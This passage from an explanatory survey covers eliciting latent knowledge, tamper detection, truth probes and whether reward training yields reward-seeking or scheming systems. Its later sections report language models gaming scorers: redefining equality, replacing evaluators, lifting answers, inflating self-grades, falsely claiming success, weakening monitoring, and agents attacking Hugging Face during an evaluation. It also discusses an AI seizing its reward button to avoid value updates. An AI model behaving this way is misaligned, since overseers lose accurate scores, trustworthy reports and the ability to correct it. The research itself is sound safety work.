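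Another strategy changes the training objective instead of the labels. The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. The human simulator needs that video, while the direct translator needs only the diamond's location, which the predictor may have worked out earlier. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it relies on, and also for its own computation, so that it can't redo the predictor's work with little penalty.

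Penalising reporters for taking longer fails when a thief first rigs the camera perfectly and decides later whether to steal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor computes the rigging at step 4, the theft at step 7 and the full video at step 10. An honest reporter has to wait until step 7 and a human simulator until step 10, so the penalty favours the honest reporter of the two. But a third reporter could answer "there" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. It can stop at step 4, so the penalty favours it if this shortcut ever saves time in training.

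Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses a proposal to reward reporters for giving more varied answers. Two situations can produce the same video while the diamond is present in only one, and only the direct translator would give different answers for the two. But a reporter could earn the same reward by adding random variation to its answers.

Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy once they can describe a plausible network on which it fails. Their counterexamples show that these strategies are not guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail in practice. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

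### Several measurements of one outcome

Redwood Research later ran experiments on a narrower version of the problem. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) assume that designers measure one outcome in several ways. In a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes all good even though the outcome is bad. A detector has to tell these fakes from real successes without any labelled examples of fakes.

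Their version of the diamond is an object in a list in a short computer program. Part of the program tries to protect it and another part tries to remove it. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the list's printed contents include the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock, and rewrite the functions that report shine and contents. One in five of the untrusted training examples where all three measurements were good was a fake.

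Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, and then tried several ways of turning it into a detector. Most of these use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains the probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. The idea is that tampering often fails halfway. If someone hacks one of two cameras, the footage won't match, and successful tampering may look similar inside the model.
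- *Dirtiness probing* trains the probe to separate trusted successes from all apparent successes in the untrusted set, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the activations that best shows whether all measurements are good, and then trains a probe on the trusted set.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model but leaves out the overall verdict on apparent successes in the untrusted set.

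Each method's score is the probability that it rates a random real success above a random fake, a measure called AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Task | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the list? | shine, hardness, printed contents | all four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Did an AI in a story reach its profit target? | three checks by an auditor | the three probing methods beat the baselines, exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
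| Does a text meet a certain condition? | three traces of edits that the condition triggers | evidence and dirtiness probing beat the baselines |
| Is a program correct? | its test results | no method beat the simplest baselines |

On the diamond task, evidence probing scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about how close this comes to a probe trained on the true labels, calling the gap small in some places and large in another.

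It's also unclear whether the detectors found anything like knowledge of the diamond. When Roger and colleagues replaced the programming keywords with random letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than an understanding of code. Exclusion fine-tuning did no better than a simpler version without the step meant to make the method work.

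Another weakness of evidence probing, which its inventors point out, is that it may penalize an agent for protecting its sensors. If the agent stops a thief from faking the readings, the example still contains signs of tampering, even though the readings are true.

### Directions for truth

A more general readout would detect whether any given statement is true. Most work on this looks for a direction $w$ in the activations such that $w\cdot z$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. These probes can fail on new kinds of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but probes trained on one type of lying scored about 0.28 on another group of datasets, which is worse than chance.

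Training a probe on every type of data at once gave high scores on all of them, so a more general direction exists in those models. But this requires labels for every type, and people have no labels for the perfect screen. Further training of the model can also move the directions. Probes transferred much worse between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods in chat models than in the base models they came from, so designers would have to recheck a readout after each round of training.

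*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that truth has no single direction across tasks. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only between tasks with similar directions. The paper calls such pairs nearly orthogonal, but that term is too strong for cosines near 0.5, which correspond to angles of about 60 degrees.

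Some failures may come from reading the wrong part of the network. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements got the negated versions almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but handled them well in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. Designers can choose a good layer for negation by testing probes on labeled negated statements, but they can't do the same for tampering they don't understand, because they can't label examples of it.

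Other methods do without labels. Contrast-consistent search, from 2022, looks for a direction that gives a statement $x$ and its negation confident, opposite scores:

$$p(x)+p(\text{not }x)\approx 1$$

Truth satisfies this condition, but so do the opinions of any consistent person. The method can therefore find a human simulator as easily as a direct translator.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure. They gave a model a correct and an incorrect solution to each of several maths problems, and added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. They also asked about the factual accuracy of political statements. Methods that use no labels, and probes trained on easier questions, did worse when another feature stood out more than truth. On the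 political statements, most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Combining methods only partly helped.

These results qualify the claim in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) that training without human labels can match or exceed human supervision. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets are too easy, because they contain no feature more salient than truth. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that models trained only on easier questions failed to generalise to harder ones, which also weakens the hope that a reporter will do so.

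Asking a model about its statements sometimes detects lies better than probing its activations. Anthropic tested lie detection on models it had trained to lie. Asking a model to classify its own statements scored 0.82 on average, and the best method, asking a version of the model trained for honesty, scored 0.88. Probes scored lower than both. However, the models had not learned to defend their lies when questioned, so a model that lies more consistently might be harder to catch this way.

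Research on hidden facts supports the same conclusion. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by reading the model's activations and by prompting alone. The later *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* used three families of models that denied having the secret knowledge. Writing the start of a model's answer and letting it continue worked best in every setting. In both studies, the researchers knew the secret and could check whether they had found it.

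### Good readings with unusual causes

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes an approach that might not require designers to find the diamond in the network. They would first explain why the predictor forecasts a visible diamond in ordinary cases, where the cause is light reflecting off a stable object. For a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, they could reject the plan without knowing what went wrong. They would also reject some good plans, because an unfamiliar way of protecting the diamond might have an unusual explanation too.

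Early tests looked promising. EleutherAI researchers trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". According to their *mad research update*, a simple detector told the two modes apart with an average AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) then tried a wide range of detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked on all models and tasks. They thought the technique might be useful in low-stakes settings, but was not yet ready for high-stakes ones.

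It is hard to decide what counts as a cause inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current methods for breaking down activations show which features are active, while the mechanisms that produce them lie in the network's parameters. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) therefore compares examples by how much they depend on the same parameters, and flags an output that shares too little with a trusted set. This comes closer to the original idea, but the trusted set still has to include enough of the ordinary ways a diamond can stay safe.

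### From a readout to a utility function

Even a perfect reporter would answer only factual questions, and most of what people want is harder to express. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to build a utility function from simple facts. A person uses the reporter to check what would happen to them over the next 24 hours, such as whether they would be safe and fed, and picks the future version of themselves they would most trust to decide. That version picks a later one, and so on, until the last one judges the AI's action. The AI has to predict all these choices, and small errors could add up across the steps. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already depend on their future selves in a similar way.

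The reporter's errors become more serious once an agent searches for plans that score well, because the search favours plans that the reporter overrates, just as it does with an inaccurate world model. A test score is an average over collected cases, so it is a poor guide to the most overrated plan an agent could find. Roger and colleagues set a threshold for evidence probing that let through 3.8% of the fakes. If each new way of tampering independently had a 3.8% chance of passing, an agent that tried 18 of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one through, and an agent that tried 100 would have a 98% chance. Roger and colleagues used fixed examples, so their scores don't measure how often the probes would catch an agent that is trying to get past them.

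Researchers have since trained models against such readouts, with mixed results. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes as the reward for training a language model to correct its own false claims. Combined with choosing the best of 32 samples, this training reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and the rest came from the corrections, both directly and through their effect on later text. This shows that a probe can be a useful training signal for at least a limited amount of optimisation.

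The probe in that experiment read the features of the base model, not those of the model being trained. If the base model stays fixed, the trained model can mislead the probe only through the text it writes. If the probe instead reads the model being trained, training can also mislead the probe by changing the activations without changing the behaviour.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. The detector responded to whether a statement was true, even on quite unfamiliar material. But it also relied partly on irrelevant patterns, and the researchers could fool it with a response they wrote by hand. Training can exploit the same patterns without anyone intending it.

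On this evidence, a readout can serve as a utility function only when optimisation is limited and people can check the facts it reports in cases much like those the agent will face. Designers can reduce the optimisation pressure on the readout by keeping it out of training and using it only to inspect finished plans. But if they reject each plan it flags and ask the agent for another, they are still selecting for plans that pass.

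## Whether training on reward produces a system that pursues reward (from 2022)

AIXI pursues reward because Hutter wrote reward into its formula. Nobody writes a goal into a neural network this way. Engineers reward some of its outputs, an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that similar outputs become more likely, and the result may or may not be a system that is after reward. Discussions of this question often run together three claims:

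- Designers can express any goal as a reward for an agent to maximise (the reward hypothesis).
- Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.
- A system trained on reward will want reward.

Someone could accept that reward can express every goal and that maximising it takes intelligence, but still doubt that a trained system will pursue reward.

### Expressing a goal as a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. Four conditions come from classical decision theory:

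- *Completeness:* for any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- *Transitivity:* the rankings never run in a circle.
- *Independence:* mixing both options with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity:* if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function $u$ over histories. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the change in $u$, but computing it might require a memory of the whole history. A fifth condition removes that requirement. Let $t$ be a single observation and action, and $h$ whatever comes after it. The condition guarantees that

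$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le1$$

Putting the same first step in front of two futures can shrink the difference in value between them, but it can't reverse their order.

An agent that can't see the plate and has to place exactly one apricot on it breaks this condition. Waiting is better than placing an apricot if the agent has just placed one, but worse if it has just waited. Because the first step changes which of the two futures is better, no reward for single steps fits the goal. The designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on how many apricots the agent has already placed.

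Bowling and colleagues show that an ordinary goal, such as maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit, can also violate the older conditions of independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward also can't represent values that someone considers impossible to compare, as some people consider justice and mercy to be.

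If the goal is only a certain behaviour, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a construction that rewards the agent with +1 when it does what the desired policy would do, and −1 otherwise. This is nearly useless in practice, for the same reason as the history function that Everitt and colleagues described.

These results concern which rewards a designer could write down. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does and to compute the reward from those observations, but they assume that the agent receives the reward unaltered.

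### Pebbles and squirrels

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximise reward. In one example, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn how tides distribute pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or set up a company. They also conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would develop such abilities, but they do not guarantee how quickly. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) dispute that a single-number reward is enough.

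The pebble example assumes that collecting pebbles is the best way to get the reward. An agent that could set the counter directly might need many abilities to reach and protect it, but it probably wouldn't need to know about tides.

The hypothesis also leaves open what goes on inside the agent. Silver and colleagues describe a squirrel's behaviour as maximising something like satiation. That description would be just as accurate if the squirrel behaved this way because it likes nuts, without thinking about satiation.

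### What a reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that training probably won't usually produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. If such an agent were rewarded with a button press for getting an apricot, it would prefer a button press and an empty plate to an apricot and no button press.

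In his example, a person presses a button when a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The press triggers an update that makes the robot's network more likely to act the same way in similar situations. The network was probably processing rubbish and bins when it acted, so the update strengthens computations about them.

Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these updates. It can then predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more. But its training has not made it act to get updates, so the prediction gives it no reason to press. If it has come to want a tidy room, the prediction gives it a reason not to press, because time spent pressing the button is time not spent tidying. The realistic chess agent refused to rewrite its utility function for the same reason.

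Turner allows that reward can become a goal. If a network already happens to be reasoning about reward when it succeeds, the update strengthens that reasoning. He expects capable agents to care about reward to some degree, but not as their main goal. He also acknowledges that human preferences are awkward for his view, since he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

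Turner has since narrowed the argument. In the original essay, he claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022, he withdrew this as a general description and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023, he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan.

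### A sum for two actions

The case for Turner's view is easiest to see in a network with only two actions. Honest work earns a reward of $r_H$ and tampering earns $r_T$. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of tampering:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

A basic policy-gradient algorithm lets the network act, then changes $\theta$ in proportion to the reward multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of the action it took. That derivative is $1-p$ for tampering and $-p$ for honest work. Weighting each action by how often the network takes it gives the average push towards tampering:

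$$p\cdot r_T(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot r_H(-p)=p(1-p)(r_T-r_H)$$

The factor $p$ is there because the algorithm learns about tampering only when the network tampers. With invented rewards of 0.5 for honest work and 1 for tampering, and a step size of 1, the starting value of $p$ makes an enormous difference:

| Starting probability of tampering | Average push | Average-sized updates until tampering is as likely as honest work |
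|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 28 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | about 2,000,000 |

A larger reward for tampering does little to make the network learn it. To get the push in the first row, tampering would have to earn about 45,000 more reward than honest work. A network that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of tampering on each attempt has only about a 10% chance of doing it even once in 100,000 attempts. If it does, that one success raises the chance per attempt to about 2.7 in a million.

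Convergence theorems are a poor guide to whether training on reward produces a system that pursues reward. Some algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume the agent explores more than any real agent could survive. For example, a robot that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself.

The sum has one parameter for one choice, whereas a large network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so rewarding one behaviour can make another more likely. Tampering could therefore become common without ever being rewarded. The sum also doesn't show why a network tampers. A network that has learned to tamper at the first row's rate may be pursuing reward, or it may have acquired a habit of editing a particular file.

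### Planners and systems that know about training

The factor $p$ disappears if the agent plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent called PlaNet, which learns one model that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward in each state. It simulates many sequences of actions, adds up the predicted reward for each, and refines the best ones. If such an agent predicted a reward of 1 for tampering and 0.5 for honest work, it would tamper the first time its search generated a plan to do so.

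But the agent has to make that prediction about a situation it has never been in. A reward model that responds to apricots would give the tampering plan 0, and one that responds to button presses would give it 1. Ordinary experience fits both models, as it did with the number on the magic box and the camera that read it. If the agent tampers even once and keeps learning from the reward it receives, its reward model will shift towards the button.

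Turner concedes much of this by restricting his argument to model-free methods, but the argument still covers an important case. Ngo and colleagues expect that developers will first train a large model on text and then fine-tune it with model-free reinforcement learning. They also expect such a model to have "situational awareness", the ability to use facts about itself, such as which behaviour its supervisors are looking for and how they are probably training it. The model could infer from its training text that tampering was possible, without having to discover this by chance. Its starting $p$ could then be well above one in a million.

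A system can understand how its reward is produced without having a motive to exploit that process, as Turner's robot shows. So the model-free case depends on whether training strengthens reasoning about reward wherever such reasoning appears. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in ways he hadn't yet analysed.

### How often reward and task come apart

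In the discussion below Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argued that selection would favour reward-seeking. A system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent selects for policies that get more reward, so he expected it to find reward-seeking policies over time.

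The essay had anticipated an argument of this sort. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Turner added that evolution selected people for genetic fitness without making them pursue it. Christiano thought the comparison with people was weak, because so much goes on in a brain besides learning from reward. He also pointed out that selecting for reward is equivalent to selecting for the task only if the two coincide perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

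Steve Byrnes, another commenter, thought the agent might come to want the task, the reward, or both early in training, while the two still coincide. If it comes to want the task and is already fairly clever by the time they diverge, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes would have softened Turner's conclusion from "won't" to "won't necessarily".

Lukas Finnveden's reply to him seems to identify the crux. An agent might avoid one spectacular opportunity to seize its reward, but it will still encounter small discrepancies between the reward and the intended outcome in nearly every task. For example, when people rate its answers, it can almost always score slightly higher by considering what the raters will like.

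In the two-action sum, now let $p$ be the probability that the network reasons about its raters, and suppose that doing so earns only 0.02 more on average. If it reasons this way in one task out of ten, the push towards doing so is $0.1\times0.9\times0.02=0.0018$. That is 3,600 times the push towards the rare tampering, even though tampering's advantage was 25 times as large. Designers who worry mainly about a dramatic takeover of the reward channel may therefore be focusing on the less likely route to a reward-seeking system.

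Ngo and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Goals about the feedback mechanism, such as maximising the number a supervisor records, correlate with reward even in tasks where the supervisor is mistaken, and directly influencing the mechanism can earn a high reward whatever the reward function is.

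### Which motives training selects

*Physics of RL*, a post from 2026, builds these ideas into a small mathematical model. In each training environment, the network reasons about reward with probability $p$ and otherwise relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

$$p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L$$

where $s_R$ and $s_L$ are its average rewards with and without such reasoning. This is the two-action sum again, except that $s_R$ and $s_L$ can also improve. If the specific skills improve quickly, the gap between them closes and the push towards reward-seeking stops. In the extreme case, the network could memorise a good action for every environment and never represent reward at all.

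Training in varied environments changes the result. Knowing how to stack blocks doesn't help with writing sonnets, but asking what the grader wants can help with both. If reasoning about reward transfers between environments and specific skills don't, each new environment further reinforces reasoning about reward. In the model's simulations, reward-seeking took over once the environments were varied enough, and a lower starting probability meant that more variety was needed. This also answers Turner's question of why an agent should think about reward any more than about the blue wall of the room it is tidying, since reward is relevant in every room and the wall helps in only one.

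A reader of the post noted that arithmetic also transfers well and isn't reward-seeking, so general skills might fill the same role. The post describes its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models. It gives a reasonable account of what to measure but no evidence about what existing training does.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) starts from what it calls the behavioural selection model, in which a pattern of reasoning gains influence if the actions it leads to in training cause the training process to keep that pattern. Three families of motive meet this condition equally well.

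| Motive | Why it earns high reward in training |
|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | the system wants reward, or something close to it, such as remaining in use |
| Scheming | the system wants something else in the long run, and high reward helps it gain the power to get it |
| A patchwork of narrower motives | each motive, such as flattering the user, happens to pay off in training |

All three behave alike in training, so something other than reward must determine which one emerges. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming over the patchwork. A schemer also has to keep checking whether earning reward still serves its long-term goal. In training it always does, so the check never changes the schemer's behaviour and might disappear. Redwood Research still considers it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise.

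Reward is also only one candidate within the first family. A policy-gradient algorithm reinforces the action at step $t$ according to its return, the discounted sum of rewards from then on:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

A system could therefore come to want a high return for its present action and be indifferent to the rest of the episode. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, this doesn't change its ordinary behaviour. It might make the system less dangerous, though, because seizing control in a single action is much harder than in a thousand. Redwood Research suggests that MONA, which rewards one step at a time, could be used to produce such systems deliberately.

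A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out a system's own reflection on its motives, which might be the dominant influence. It also predicts that motives will keep changing after training as systems share memories and influence one another.

### Goals about the world that nobody chose

If Turner is right, training could do part of what Dewey and Hibbard wanted, by giving a system an environmental goal without anyone having to identify apricots in its world model. But his argument about red objects also applies here. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that goes along with reward, not only the intended goal, so an agent trained on apricots might come to want round orange objects on plates.

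Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent competently went on collecting keys it had no use for. The reward was sound, and the agent hadn't tampered with it. Ngo and colleagues worry about a larger version of this mistake, in which training teaches a system to pursue resources for their own sake because so many tasks require them.

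A system with a goal other than reward can also have reasons to interfere with its reward channel. Quintin Pope remarks in a note to Turner's essay that an AI would probably want control of the reward button, if only to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Until it had that control, it might earn high reward on purpose so that training would change it less. People watching would see it work for reward and then seize the button, as they would expect of a reward maximiser.

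A third possibility is that a system treats reward as evidence, rather than wanting it or simply having its habits shaped by it. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that reward signals in people and other animals are evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind is trying to estimate and increase. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. This account describes natural minds as value learners. It protects against wireheading only if the signal is right on average. In one of his examples, the quantity that matters is healthy eating but the signal is sugar, so the learner never arrives at the right values.

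If Turner is wrong and training produces reward-seekers, they may at least be easier to recognise. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", in which developers give a system real control over its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about its current reward has little to lose by doing so. A schemer would leave the reward alone to avoid being caught, and an agent that wanted something other than reward, such as keys, might also leave it alone. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and developers who train away bad results could teach it not to believe such offers.

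## What language models do when they can reach their own scoring (from 2024)

A language model working as an agent can run commands and edit files, possibly including the program that scores its work. Researchers can therefore observe what trained models do when they have a chance to tamper, a question not settled by the theory of what reward trains. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) investigated reward tampering in such models. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) groups that paper with later studies in which agents disabled checks, leaked correct labels or falsified intermediate results.

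Researchers usually call any cheating on a score "reward hacking", whether the model exploits a measure that works as built or interferes with the measuring. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case of exploitation. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then brought up goblins and gremlins far too often. They had not tampered with the reward model, so protecting it better would not have helped.

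### A model that sets its own grade

The easiest way to study interference is to let a model score itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) begin by working out when this should lead to cheating. They assume one action, $a_w$, is always available and always produces the maximum reward of 1, while honest work produces at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ per step. The reward at each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the reward at the step before.

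Always choosing $a_w$ is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that works honestly for one step and does whatever is best afterwards gets at most $r_{\text{task}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The advantage of manipulating at once is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

Unlike the delusion box, this manipulation always works and costs nothing, so the agent has no threshold of confidence to reach before trying it.

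Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three arms:

| Arm | What the model produces | What sets its reward | Average grade minus accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | an answer | an external score | no grade |
| Honest | an answer and a grade for it | an external score | about 0.55 |
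| Selfgrade | an answer and a grade for it | its own grade | about 0.92 |

In the Selfgrade arm, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the Control arm. Mistral also inflated its grades but still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic, so a model can cheat on a task while learning it.

The Honest and Selfgrade arms use the same prompts, so the difference between them shows the effect of controlling the reward. But more than half of the 0.92 gap also appeared in the Honest arm, where a high grade earned no reward. Some of this may come from the external score, ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that rates it highly looks overconfident.

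Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks, because the gap was 0.92 for summaries and only about 0.20 for film reviews. But the gap can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classified 80% of reviews correctly could inflate its grades by at most 0.20, even if it gave itself full marks every time, so this comparison is weak evidence that ambiguity matters.

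The experiment is also limited evidence about models' goals. Africa and Ting gave the models control of the reward, so they only had to learn to write a high number. Training that reinforces whatever behavior earned reward could produce this habit in a model with no concept of reward.

### Answers taken from the scorer

Larger models have found ways to reach their scoring without anyone giving them control of it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives three examples:

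- Asked to write fast code for a graphics processor, o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer in the scorer's memory and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the scorer needed to time it properly.
- In another task, o3 redefined equality so that the scorer's comparison of two results always came out true.
- In a programming contest task, it replaced the function that evaluated solutions with one that always reported success.

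Returning the scorer's own answer exploits a scorer that still works, since it correctly marks the answer as right. Disabling the timing step, redefining equality and replacing the evaluator all interfere with the measurement. The first program used both kinds of exploit, and METR's figures count them together.

METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of an early o3 version's runs on the HCAST collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another collection, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%, and it occurred in every run of one RE-Bench task. The model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which made cheating easier and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. METR thought it could have missed a significant number of cases.

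Earlier systems, such as the boat-racing agent, had no representation of what their designers intended. METR asked o3 whether its plan to return the scorer's answer followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain some of the cheating.

METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version, and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results:

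| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| none | 80% |
| use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| do not cheat | 80% |
| do not reward hack | 70% |
| the work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The table therefore can't show that any of these instructions raised or lowered the rate, but it shows that o3 often planned to cheat after the user had asked it not to. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had tried its tasks, even though it paid them more for higher scores. These people had other ways to cheat, though, such as starting the clock late.

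### Success or failure

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to make some capability measurements hard to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

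| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR relied partly on other benchmark results to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

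METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs and using forbidden strategies, so it doesn't separate interference from exploitation. The two examples it gives for GPT-5.6 Sol are of the model obtaining information about hidden tests and finding hidden source code that described the expected answer. Rogero's survey includes several similar cases from 2026:

| Model and test | What it did |
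|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode | tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, using various methods to get at the grading rubric |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answers, with 2 successes and 16 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | retrieved a known solution in 63% of the problems it solved, according to another model that audited the runs |

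In all of these examples, the scorer could still tell right answers from wrong ones, but a right answer did not show that the model had worked it out. Better protection for the scoring code would not fix this unless it also kept the answers out of the model's reach.

More capable models don't always cheat more. Rogero reports that they did in a comparison by Cursor, which makes programming software, except among GPT models, and on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. These tests differ in difficulty and in how easy they are to exploit, so their results don't establish a single trend.

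The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, searched records of people working with coding agents for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. According to Rogero, nearly 2% of the sessions in one data set contained a severe case. False claims of success interfere with how users measure the work, because users often rely on the agent's account of what it did.

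The effects of tampering can last longer in agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* points out that later versions inherit these changes. If one version removes a check to get a better score, its successors start without it, and their own changes can add to the damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an investigation for METR that included six days at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Such understanding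 helps with both kinds of cheating, though it doesn't alter the scorer. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, which makes conclusions about the agents' motives less certain.

### What learning to cheat does to other behaviour

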